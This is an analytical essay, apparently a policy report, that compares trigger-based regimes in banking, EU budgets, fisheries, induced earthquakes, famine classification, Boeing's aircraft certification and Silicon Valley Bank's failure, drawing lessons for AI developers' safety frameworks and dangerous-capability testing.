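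| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Regulators can restrict deposits that the bank obtains through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stricter measures, which can include dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets, whatever the other ratios | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

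It is hard to say how much the law raised bank capital. Failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, but the economy was growing for most of that time, so banks would have been healthier even without the law. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the mandatory steps. If so, much of the law's benefit comes from banks that never cross a threshold, and counting troubled banks will not measure it.

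Early research on the trigger itself was less encouraging. One study from the 1990s applied the new categories to banks from 1984 to 1989 and found that most of those at significant risk of failing would not have counted as undercapitalised. Another found that the capital ratio would probably prompt action only after examiners knew of a bank's problems.

The first severe test came in 2008. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 were open and out of trouble.

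All 270 failures of banks that had triggered prompt corrective action cost the deposit insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, against 29.1% for another 25 banks that failed without ever triggering the rule. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the rule reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but it could not distinguish this reduction from chance. The comparison group was small, and its banks were larger and probably weak in different ways. The comparison also leaves out any bank that recovered because of the threat of the rule. The results suggest that the rule did not noticeably reduce losses when banks failed, but they do not show that it had no effect.

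Capital turned out to be a late indicator, because a bank's loans go bad before the losses reduce its capital. In early 2007, the share of bad loans at banks that would later fail was already twice that of their healthy peers, and by the end of the year it was three times as large. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Others ran short of cash while their capital still looked adequate, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023.

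Regulators usually knew something was wrong before a bank failed. In a sample of 252 failed banks, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. For later failures the figure was about 22%, so regulators did learn. The law required them to act on the capital ratio, which moved late, and let them decide how to respond to the earlier signs. In a review published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the regulators' inspectors general concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately and that its reliance on capital limited what it could do.

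GAO recommended adding earlier triggers, such as loan quality. An earlier trigger would catch more healthy banks. At the end of 2009 there were 702 banks on the problem list, and 157 banks failed in 2010, so at least 545 listed banks did not fail that year. Closing every listed bank would be absurd, but requiring an inspection or limiting growth might be well justified. GAO's watch-list figures cannot show where to set such a trigger, because GAO compiled them by looking back at banks that had failed.

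### Budget rules and fiscal councils in the European Union

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact applies triggers to governments. If a country's deficit passes 3% of GDP, the EU can open an Excessive Deficit Procedure and ask for corrections. Other rules cover public debt, the growth of spending, and the structural balance, which is the budget balance excluding temporary measures and the effects of booms and recessions.

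Larch and Santacroce (2020), in *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules*, compared each country's figures with the four rules, ignoring the many legal exceptions. Their database, now the European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*, covers 1998 to 2025. Up to 2021, governments complied in just over half of cases. Countries with very high debt complied 33% of the time and low-debt countries 67%. It is unclear which causes which, because a country that keeps breaking deficit rules will end up with more debt. Some scores are hypothetical, because the database applies rules to years before they existed and to countries before they joined.

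The pattern over time is more worrying than the average because, as with bank capital, the best-known indicator looked healthiest shortly before the financial crisis. In 2007, more than 80% of member states met the deficit and debt rules. Tax revenue rises in a boom, so the headline deficit shrinks even if the government does nothing. The rules on spending and the structural balance correct for this, and far fewer countries met those.

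Governments also adapted to the details of the rules. From 2011, the EU treated a country as broadly compliant if it missed the spending or structural target by no more than 0.5% of GDP. In the following years, the average shortfall of non-compliant countries moved towards 0.5%, which suggests governments treated the margin for error as part of their allowance.

The other governments decide whether to enforce the rules. In November 2003 the European Commission proposed stepping up the procedures against Germany and France, and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, refused. When countries were under the procedure, their structural balances were about 0.5% of GDP closer to target and their spending about 1% closer. But countries enter the procedure after bad years and might have improved without it. Many of these cases also fell in the early 2010s, when bond investors were pressing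 the same governments to cut deficits.

The determination problem in public budgets lies mostly in the forecasts. A finance ministry that expects high growth can plan more spending and still appear to meet its target. *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* (Jonung and Larch, 2006) found that biased growth forecasts had helped to produce excessive deficits in some euro-area countries, and suggested that the bias might be political. In a VoxEU column summarising their 2022 research, Roel Beetsma and colleagues reported that the average error in budget forecasts across all 27 EU member states from 1998 to 2020 was close to zero, but only because cautious forecasts by some governments offset habitually optimistic ones by others, such as Italy. When growth fell one percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance worsened by about a quarter of a point.

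Nearly every EU country now has an independent fiscal council that makes or assesses the growth forecast. Councils generally cannot stop a budget. According to the IMF's *The Functions and Impact of Fiscal Councils*, they work by making a broken commitment more damaging to a government's reputation and electoral prospects.

Regressions on the 27 member states give some support to this. They compare each country with itself over time, allow for shocks common to all countries in a given year, and control for debt and the state of the economy. With a council in place, the typical error in budget forecasts is smaller by about 1% of GDP, roughly two-thirds of the average error. Compliance with spending and budget-balance rules also improves by about 1% of GDP, but compliance with debt rules does not improve. Both improvements only just reach the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance,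 and councils have no clear effect on growth forecasts.

Two details make these estimates more believable. First, the council's effect on compliance is no longer distinguishable from zero once the regression accounts for errors in the budget forecast, as one would expect if councils work largely by getting governments to forecast more honestly. Second, stricter fiscal rules are associated with *more* optimistic budget forecasts. A government facing a tight limit has more to gain from an optimistic forecast, just as an AI developer facing an expensive safeguard has more to gain from testing half-heartedly. If so, making a threshold stricter may be partly self-defeating when the regulated party still decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

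### Whether the councils caused the discipline

Countries with a council founded before 2011 have compliance scores about 20 percentage points higher than the rest. But the councils may not be the cause, because a country that cares about sound budgets may be more likely both to set up a council and to obey the rules.

Comparing each country with itself over time removes permanent differences between countries, such as a long tradition of thrift, but not changes in a country's attitude to thrift. A government elected to fix the public finances might found a council and cut the deficit in the same year, and the cut would then appear in the regression as an effect of the council.

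The EU's 2011 reforms offer a better comparison in principle. They required governments to have their forecasts produced or endorsed independently, so some countries created councils because they had to. If those councils also improved forecasts, it would be much harder to attribute the improvement to a government's preference for budget discipline. Researchers have compared councils that countries founded by choice with those founded under outside pressure, but there were too few to give a reliable answer. They also looked for an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a country has a council without otherwise affecting its budget, and found none suitable.

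A council's exact powers probably matter too. Belgium has one of the older councils, yet its budgets have still tended to fall short of plan. Beetsma and colleagues found hints that councils improve accuracy only if they have a high media presence. They also prefer councils that write the growth forecast to councils that only endorse it. Refusing to endorse is a "nuclear option" that a council will save for extreme cases, so the government can still slightly skew its numbers. An outside evaluator whose only power is to denounce an AI developer publicly would have the same difficulty.

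The selection problem will be at least as bad for AI. A company that invites outside evaluators is probably more careful than one that does not, so a good safety record at the first would be weak evidence of what evaluators would achieve at the second.

### Catch limits and scientific advice

Fisheries managers come closest to having an automatic response. A harvest control rule sets the share of a fish stock that boats may catch, and lowers that share once the stock falls below a trigger point. Suppose boats may take 20% of a stock when it is at or above 80,000 tonnes, and the share falls in proportion to the stock below that. The catch limit is 16,000 tonnes when the stock is 80,000 tonnes, but only 4,000 tonnes when the stock is 40,000 tonnes, because the share has also halved to 10%. Halving the stock therefore cuts the limit by three-quarters without any negotiation over the cut.

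In the EU, fisheries ministers negotiate catch limits. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, recommends a limit for each stock, often using a rule of this type. The ministers then meet behind closed doors for three days a year and set the binding limits. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) covers about 3,000 of these decisions from 2001 to 2015, roughly half of which could be matched to scientific advice. On average, ministers set limits 20% above the advice. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but about seven in ten limits exceeded the advice throughout.

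The figures depend on some judgement calls. Carpenter and colleagues counted a limit set below the advice as zero excess, so caution about one stock could not offset generosity about another. This is reasonable, because a cautious herring limit does not protect cod, but it raises the average. Where the sea areas in the scientific advice did not match those in the ministers' limits, the researchers split the advice equally between areas. They had asked the Commission how it matches the areas, without success. The downward trend may also overstate the improvement in ministers' willingness to follow advice, since advice is easier to follow when stocks recover and the recommended limits rise.

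Countries facing the deepest recommended cuts also tended to get limits that exceeded the scientists' advice by the most. Part of this is arithmetic, since if ministers repeated last year's limit, a deeper recommended cut would produce a larger excess. But a harvest control rule exists to prevent ministers from repeating last year's limit when a stock has fallen. An earlier study, covering 1984 to 1992, likewise found that ministers followed the advice well only when it called for small changes. AI developers could easily do the same with a safety framework, following its undemanding early steps but not its burdensome last one.

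Things have improved since, though the evidence is mixed. *Landing the blame* (2020), the last in an annual series by the New Economics Foundation, a campaigning think tank, still found that ministers consistently set limits above the advice. The European Commission's *EU Fisheries Ministers Agree on Fishing Opportunities for 2026* puts 81% of Atlantic limits at levels consistent with maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support indefinitely. That figure covers only stocks that the EU manages alone, so it is not comparable with Carpenter's seven in ten. According to the European Commission (2026), average fishing pressure in the Greater North Sea fell from 73% above the sustainable target in 2003 to 5% below it in 2023, and in the Baltic from 49% above to 39% below. The timing fits the idea that following advice helps, but much else changed in those twenty years.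 The EU record also cannot show what a harvest control rule would do if ministers had no power to depart from it.

Independent scientists can also be wrong. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Rainer Froese and colleagues argue that EU stock assessments are systematically too high, as their institute GEOMAR (2025) reports. If scientists overestimate a stock by 20% and ministers then add 20% to the recommended catch, the limit is 44% too high. Froese wants a new body with "the same level of independence as a central bank" (idw, 2025) to set limits that ministers may not exceed. The Thünen Institute, Germany's federal research institute for fisheries, replies that the article is an opinion piece built on selected examples. National fisheries institutes contribute to the assessments that Froese criticises, so they have a stake in the answer. Taking the decision away from ministers would prevent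 their 20% increase but would not correct the scientists' overestimate.

### Independence, formulas and the conditions AI lacks

Of the three outside bodies, only the bank regulator makes a fully independent finding, one that the regulated party neither controls nor can overrule. Even bank regulators rely heavily on figures that the banks themselves report. A fiscal council can embarrass a government, and ICES can only advise. The case for independence therefore rests on a modest and statistically fragile benefit in public budgets, and on a long record of how fisheries ministers acted when they could overrule the scientists. The evidence is not overwhelming, but it favors independence in both fields, and the same mechanism applies to AI.

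The evidence on formulas is more mixed. State banking regulators face heavy pressure to spare failing banks, and federal regulators told GAO that the 90-day closure rule gave them the power to resist it and a procedure to follow. Under EU fiscal rules and catch limits, ministers could decide whether to apply the formulas, with the results described above. Larch and Santacroce, writing for VoxEU, found that tailoring the EU's fiscal rules to each country did not consistently raise compliance. Formulas can also be too rigid. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board warns against "mechanical" application of Stability and Growth Pact* reports that the Board made this complaint about the Commission's treatment of budget plans for 2026. For AI, this suggests reserving a binding formula for a few serious thresholds and leaving room for judgement in the steps before them.

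People could check these regimes because the figures were published. The European Fiscal Board's *Forecast Tracker* lets anyone compare official forecasts since 2001 with what happened. There is less evidence that publication alone changes behaviour, since EU governments broke their fiscal rules about half the time even though the figures were public.

| Condition | US banks | EU budgets | EU fisheries | AI commitments |
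|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of record | Since 1992 | Since 1998 | Catch limits since 1983 | Since 2023 |
| Unit | Capital as a share of assets | Share of GDP | Tonnes | Test results that differ between developers |
| Parties under the rule | More than 7,700 banks in 2010 | 27 countries | About 200 catch limits a year | Twelve published frameworks in METR's 2025 count |
| Legal authority | Regulators who must act | Ministers who may decline to act | Ministers who set the limits | Mostly the developer, with some new laws |

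The lack of an agreed unit makes it hard to check a developer's findings later. Economists can compare a deficit forecast with the actual deficit a year later, so a ministry that is always too optimistic becomes known for it. But when a developer finds that its model is below a weapons threshold, there is usually no later figure that proves the finding right or wrong. Developers could partly make up for this by publishing forecasts of their next model's scores, which could be checked in the next round of tests.

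AI developers also have less time to act than bank regulators. The median failed bank on a watch list had been on it for 631 days when it failed, yet regulators often waited until the last few months to act. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows about 36-fold in 631 days. Early indicators and a duty to act on them are therefore worth more in AI than in banking.

Legislators can supply an authority, and testers may eventually agree on units, but nobody can increase the number of AI developers available to study. GAO compared groups of 270 and 25 failed banks and could not distinguish a difference of 1 to 3 percentage points from chance. A study comparing AI developers with and without independent evaluators would include about a dozen companies, so it could detect only a very large effect.

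## Five cases that share some of AI's difficulties

AI developers do not report in agreed units, as banks, finance ministries and fishing fleets do. But some older regimes have had to work with poor measurements, no access or no enforcer. Each of the five below shares one of the difficulties that people cite when they doubt that lessons from other fields apply to AI. If a regime worked despite that difficulty, the difficulty alone cannot rule out a workable trigger for AI. The history of the regimes that didn't work can show which step failed.

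### Earthquakes that come after the pumping stops

To extract gas from shale or heat from deep rock, companies crack the rock by pumping water into it at high pressure. This can set off earthquakes, and nobody can reliably predict how large they will be. Regulators usually impose a traffic-light rule. The operator continues under green, reduces the pressure under amber, and stops when a tremor reaches the red magnitude.

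Seismologists can measure magnitude well enough, but they know much less about how a small tremor relates to the ones that follow, so regulators have set very different limits. The red light is at magnitude 4 in Alberta and was at 0.5 in England. Each unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so Alberta's limit allows about 3,000 times as much as England's did.

In December 2006, the operator of a geothermal project under the Swiss city of Basel followed its traffic-light rule and stopped pumping after a magnitude 2.6 tremor. A magnitude 3.4 quake a few hours later caused minor damage across the city, and the project never resumed.

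The outcome in Pohang, South Korea, was far worse. A geothermal company carried out five rounds of pumping, starting in January 2016. A magnitude 3.2 quake followed the third round, in April 2017, and the company resumed pumping in August and finished on 18 September. On 15 November, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake injured dozens of people and damaged thousands of buildings. A government commission later concluded that the pumping had activated an unmapped fault.

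England's limit on fracking tremors was among the strictest in the world. The government introduced it after fracking caused tremors of magnitude 2.3 and 1.5 near Blackpool in 2011. If a tremor reached magnitude 0.5 during pumping, the operator had to stop for at least 18 hours. The limit was very low because a traffic-light rule reacts only to tremors that have already happened, and a larger one may follow. Critics thought it absurdly low. PreventionWeb's *UK: Fracking causes earthquakes by design* points out that a magnitude 0.8 tremor in October 2018 shook the ground far less than a passing lorry.

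That tremor occurred at Preston New Road, where Cuadrilla had started fracking on 15 October. Within about two weeks, the company was asking for a higher limit, according to DrillOrDrop's *Tremors continue as data shows strongest seismicity followed Cuadrilla's final frack* (2019). Cuadrilla returned to the site in August 2019. On 21 August a tremor of about 1.6 occurred after the day's pumping had ended, and Hart Energy's *Britain's Cuadrilla pauses gas fracking after earth tremor* reports that the company paused for the required 18 hours. It last pumped on 23 August. A 2.9 quake followed three days later, which the British Geological Survey's *Induced seismicity update at Preston New Road, Lancashire* (2019) rates as "slightly damaging". More than 2,000 people reported feeling it.

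| Site | Warning tremor | Largest later quake | Increase in ground motion | Time since pumping stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, 2006 | 2.6 | 3.4 | About 6 times | Hours |
| Preston New Road, 2019 | 1.6 | 2.9 | About 20 times | 3 days |
| Pohang, 2017 | 3.2 | 5.5 | About 200 times | 2 months |

After a red light stops the operator, the pressure already in the rock keeps spreading. DrillOrDrop's *PNR tremor tracker 2019* (2019) counts 12 tremors above magnitude 0.5 at Preston New Road that year while no fracking was under way, and only three amber events during fracking. An 18-hour pause was too short when tremors could be delayed by days or months. DrillOrDrop describes an alternative rule that would have required Cuadrilla to let water flow back out of the well for at least 10 days after the tremor of 21 August.

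The wide margin helped because England's limit was so low. The jump from 0.5 to 2.9 was 2.4 units, about as large as the one at Pohang, but it resulted in cracked plaster and frightened people. The regulator could also do more than enforce the pause, and it suspended all fracking at the site while it considered whether the operator's plan was still adequate (Oil and Gas Authority, *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road suspended*). On 2 November 2019 the government imposed a moratorium on fracking in England because the regulator could not predict how large the tremors would be.

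The comparison with AI is fairly good, since a test score is also a poor guide to how much real danger to expect. AI harms can also occur after the developer stops, for example from weights it has already published. However, seismologists can learn from thousands of small tremors, and there may be no similar series of small incidents before an AI-assisted catastrophe.

### Declaring a famine without access

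The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system shared by UN agencies, governments and aid organisations, divides hunger into five phases. Famine is the fifth. 6abc's *Famine determined in parts of Gaza, 500,000 experiencing 'catastrophic' hunger* gives the three criteria:

- 20% of households face an extreme shortage of food
- 30% of children are acutely malnourished
- two adults or four children in every 10,000 die each day

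In a population of half a million, two deaths per 10,000 people a day would mean 100 deaths a day. An analysis team proposes the classification, and the Famine Review Committee, a panel of outside experts, then checks it. *IPC Officially Declares Famine; More than Half a Million Starving in Gaza* (Global Issues, 2025) calls the committee an independent quality control mechanism. The IPC has a threshold and a determination, but nobody is required to respond.

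Famines often happen where someone is restricting access. Israel controlled entry to Gaza, and a finding of famine there would be damaging to Israel. Aid workers could not carry out the usual surveys, which involve weighing children and measuring their height, and relied on the simpler method of measuring the upper arm with a tape. This usually identifies fewer children as malnourished, so the IPC uses a lower famine threshold for it, 15% instead of 30%.

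The IPC also has a category for incomplete evidence. FEWS NET (2025), the American famine early-warning network, explains that "famine with reasonable evidence" requires direct evidence that two of the three thresholds have been reached. Analysts must then judge from other information whether the third has probably been reached too. In Gaza, direct evidence was missing for the mortality threshold.

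On 22 August 2025, the IPC announced that famine was under way in Gaza Governorate, which contains Gaza City. Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the same day that the IPC had "twisted its own rules". In a longer rebuttal, the ministry and COGAT, the Israeli military body that coordinates aid to Gaza, said the IPC had misused the 15% threshold (Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, 2025). Alex de Waal, a scholar of famine, told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed and that measuring arms was standard practice when full data were unavailable. In December, the IPC Famine Review Committee reviewed the data again and stood by the finding (*Additional considerations from the Famine Review Committee relating to Gaza analyses*, 2025).

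De Waal and the Committee have the stronger argument on whether the IPC had changed its rules. Whether the children whose arms were measured were typical of the whole population is harder to settle, because nobody could run a proper survey. The Committee is more credible because it sometimes refuses to endorse analyses that point to famine. In June 2024 it declined to endorse a FEWS NET analysis that famine was possible, if not likely, in northern Gaza, because there was too little evidence.

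In August 2025 the Committee judged that conditions in North Gaza were as bad as those in Gaza Governorate or worse, but it had too little evidence to classify North Gaza as being in famine. A party that controls access can therefore benefit from a lack of data, even when the panel is careful. AI developers similarly control access to their models, and an evaluator who can test only a restricted version may have to report that the evidence is inconclusive.

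It is less clear that the finding changed what anyone did. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza’s Descent into Famine* recounts five earlier IPC assessments of Gaza. One, in March 2024, warned that famine was imminent, and aid rose from May to August that year. The warning may have contributed, but donors and governments were under many other pressures. By the time the IPC could confirm a famine, the deaths its criteria describe had already begun.

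The IPC reached a defensible determination because it had agreed beforehand which substitute evidence would count and how much. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the arm tape, a cheap test whose results convert in a known way to those of an expensive one. They could try to develop one while developers still give them full access.

### Boeing's judgement of its own aircraft

No new airliner may carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that it meets the safety standards. This is a very strong default, but the FAA lets manufacturers' employees, whom the manufacturers still pay, make many of the detailed findings on its behalf.

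This process includes a trigger that depends on how bad a system's failure would be. If the failure could be catastrophic, the manufacturer must show that it is extremely improbable, on the order of one per billion flight hours, and that no single fault can cause it. Less serious failures bring lighter requirements, so whoever decides how serious a failure would be also decides how much work the manufacturer must do.

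Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, but some FAA officials kept relying on the older description.

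Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over its own oversight (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Much of the production pressure came from competition with the Airbus A320neo. Competition therefore made Boeing's self-assessment worse, and it would probably do the same to self-assessment by AI developers.

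The US transport department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS even though it and Boeing had followed the established process. An inspector who checks only whether an AI developer has followed its own procedure could miss the same kind of error.

The FAA also failed when deciding whether to ground the MAX, a decision it had not delegated. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had done so. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After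 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) calls the agency's oversight "grossly insufficient". An independent regulator with a risk estimate was not enough, because no rule tied the estimate to a grounding.

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers' managers face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind a new critical feature, including how people will respond to it, before it delegates the remaining findings.

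It is too early to judge whether the new terms work. A panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, but that was a manufacturing fault that design certification could not have caught. The FAA has shown that it can take back delegated work. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume, but only in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors issue the certificates in the other weeks, so the agency can compare its findings with Boeing's.

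Of the five cases, the Boeing case is the closest match on self-assessment, because AI developers also decide how dangerous their own product is and therefore which safeguards they owe. But Boeing was using authority that its regulator had delegated to it. In most places, nobody has authority over AI releases to delegate to a developer or take back.

### Mackerel quotas that add up to too much

Mackerel in the North-East Atlantic swim through the waters of several countries and the open ocean. ICES scientists recommend a catch limit for the whole stock. The governments have to divide that limit among themselves, and nobody can impose a division on them. Around 2008, the fish began appearing in large numbers further north-west. Iceland's catch rose from 4,222 tonnes in 2006 to 112,286 in 2008, and the Faroe Islands' catch increased fivefold in 2010. The countries could not agree on new shares,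 so each set its own quota.

The result is a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cuts its quota alone bears the whole loss and leaves more mackerel for the others. According to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), catches since 2010 have exceeded the scientific advice by 39% on average, though the excess varies a lot.

| Year | Advised limit (thousand tonnes) | Change in advice from previous year | Catch (thousand tonnes) | Catch above advice |
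|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 857 | +11% | 1,161 | 35% |
| 2018 | 551 | −36% | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | +40% | 838 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922 | +20% | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | −8% | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | −7% | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2023 | 782 | −2% | 1,057 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739 | −5% | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | −22% | 755 (estimate) | 31% |
| 2026 | 174 | −70% | About 400 (expected) | 129% |

The two largest excesses came in the years when scientists asked for the deepest cuts. EU ministers' catch limits show the same pattern, which is again partly a result of arithmetic.

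The 2026 figure also shows how a disputed measurement gives governments room to choose. By September 2025, ICES estimated that the spawning stock had fallen below the level at which its ability to replenish itself is in doubt. According to the Pelagic Advisory Council (2026), which represents the fishing industry and other interested groups, the expert working group based its forecast on how many young fish had joined the stock since 2014, which led to a limit of 299,010 tonnes. A separate group, which drafts the final advice, counted only the poorer years since 2017, and the limit fell to 174,357 tonnes. The Council says the working group had considered this and found no scientific justification for it. The Council accepts the lower limit but complains that the process was opaque and has damaged confidence in ICES.

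The European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025) reports that the EU proposed a limit in line with ICES's advice at the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, and most members opposed it. On 15 December 2025, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tonnes. The Faroese government said this followed an ICES principle, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. That claim has some basis, since the number appears in ICES's own table as the result of its ordinary harvest rule. But it was 71% above what ICES advised, and the same table shows a 57% chance that it would leave the stock below the danger level in 2027.

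Under the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025), the four countries agreed to share 79.45% of the total among themselves. That leaves about a fifth for the EU, Greenland and Russia. Russia then gave itself 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5%, so the declared shares passed 100% even without counting the EU or Greenland. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) puts the expected catch for 2026 at around 400,000 tonnes.

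Some enforcement has begun. The Commission capped Russian catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. Russian boats used to take about 90% of their mackerel there or in the Commission's other regulated areas. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that members may not refuel vessels carrying mackerel above the cap or take fish from them at sea, and that the EU has turned such vessels away from its ports since July. Nobody has forced Russia to lower its quota, but these measures make the extra fish harder to land. Countries that want to restrain a foreign AI developer might also find it easier to withhold something it needs, such as chips or customers, than to compel it directly.

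In September 2026 ICES doubled its catch advice, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, and estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. A year earlier it had forecast 2.73 million for 2026 if boats took 299,010 tonnes, and only 2.78 million if they took nothing. The higher quota could hardly have made a difference that large, so the improvement must have come mainly from more young fish or a better assessment. An industry leader quoted by Strong (2026), in *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*, said that the improving stock vindicated the quota, but the four countries took a risk and seem to have been lucky.

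The mackerel countries' incentives closely resemble those of AI developers, but the countries have better information about one another. They measure catches in a common unit and can estimate each other's totals, whereas AI developers can keep their most capable models secret. The countries still overfished for fifteen years, which suggests that transparency alone may not stop a race.

### A well-capitalised bank that failed in two days

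Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held the deposits of technology start-ups. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Because SVB said it would hold most of these bonds until they matured, accounting rules let it keep them on its books at roughly what it had paid. By the end of 2022 the unrecorded losses on them were about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's $15.5 billion in capital.

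The capital ratios behind prompt corrective action did not reflect those losses, and SVB was in the top category, "well capitalised", until it failed. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes the run. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and wanted to raise capital. On 9 March customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. They asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, and the state regulator closed the bank that day. By comparison, Washington Mutual's depositors withdrew about $17 billion over some ten days before it failed in 2008.

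A trigger that gives regulators up to 90 days to close a bank is of little use when a bank collapses in two days, as SVB did. The risk, however, had been building for years. Over 94% of SVB's deposits exceeded the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first bad news. RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) notes that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve still did not lower the bank's ratings until August 2022.

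A second trigger, based on size, also worked too slowly. Banks with more than $100 billion in assets face stricter supervision, and SVB passed that mark in 2020. The inspector general found that the Federal Reserve was slow to staff the new supervision team and handled the transfer badly. Because of the phase-in periods, SVB would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024, and it doubled in size in the meantime.

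The size trigger is the more useful comparison for AI, because a model's capability can also outgrow safeguards that its developer is still building. The run is a weaker comparison, because it happened when thousands of depositors panicked at once, and a model's capabilities do not depend on what its users believe about it.

The authorities contained the damage with powers separate from the trigger. On 12 March the government guaranteed all of SVB's deposits, and the Federal Reserve began lending to other banks against bonds at face value. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion.

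### Who coped, and how far five cases can be trusted

The IPC did best at reaching a finding under pressure, thanks to its substitute evidence and review panel, but it could not make anyone respond. England's regulator did not prevent a damaging tremor, but it stopped the activity before anything worse happened. It had a wide margin and the power to go beyond its own rule. At Pohang, the operator resumed work after a strong warning, and the traffic-light system did not prevent a disaster. Outside inspection of Boeing became serious only after 346 people had died. SVB's supervisors had the information and authority to act on the early signs, but no duty to do so. The countries that fish for mackerel have never had an enforcer.

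Poor measurement was therefore less of an obstacle than one might expect. The two regimes with the worst measurements, famine and earthquakes, coped best. With Boeing, SVB and mackerel, somebody had a usable warning, but no rule or authority forced a response. This suggests that AI companies and governments should decide now who must act on the tests they have, rather than wait for better ones.

That is a hypothesis based on five cases, and the way they were chosen favours some conclusions over others. Each is included because it resembles AI in one respect, and several are well known because they went wrong. Manufacturers have certified parts of many aircraft that never crashed, and most banks that grow quickly do not collapse within days. Without comparing such cases, nobody can tell how often delegation or rapid growth stops a trigger from working. Even if the five were a random sample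 and three had failed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The labels also oversimplify the cases, some of which involve more than one difficulty. Boeing was racing Airbus, the mackerel countries disagreed about the science, and Israel's dispute with the IPC was partly about measurement. AI developers may face all five difficulties at once, and none of these cases shows how well a regime would work under those conditions.

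## Experiments that measure dangerous AI capabilities

Famine analysts agreed in advance how much weight to give an arm measurement, but AI developers have no such agreement about their tests. Each has to make its own case for whether its test results show that a model is dangerous. The table uses the example of a developer that fears its model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Step | What the developer does | How error enters |
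|---|---|---|
| Written threat | Describes the attacker, the weapon and the model's part in making it | The real attacker may have more skill or money |
| Proxy test | Chooses a harmless task of similar difficulty | The task may leave out the hardest step |
| Elicitation | Tries to get the model to show its full ability | Poor instructions or too little computing power hide some of it |
| Score | Counts successes | A small trial can give a misleading answer by chance |
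| Judgement | Decides whether the model has crossed the threshold | The people deciding may want a particular answer |

A trial's result can depend a good deal on who plays the attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial that recruits only novices understates the danger from people with that training.

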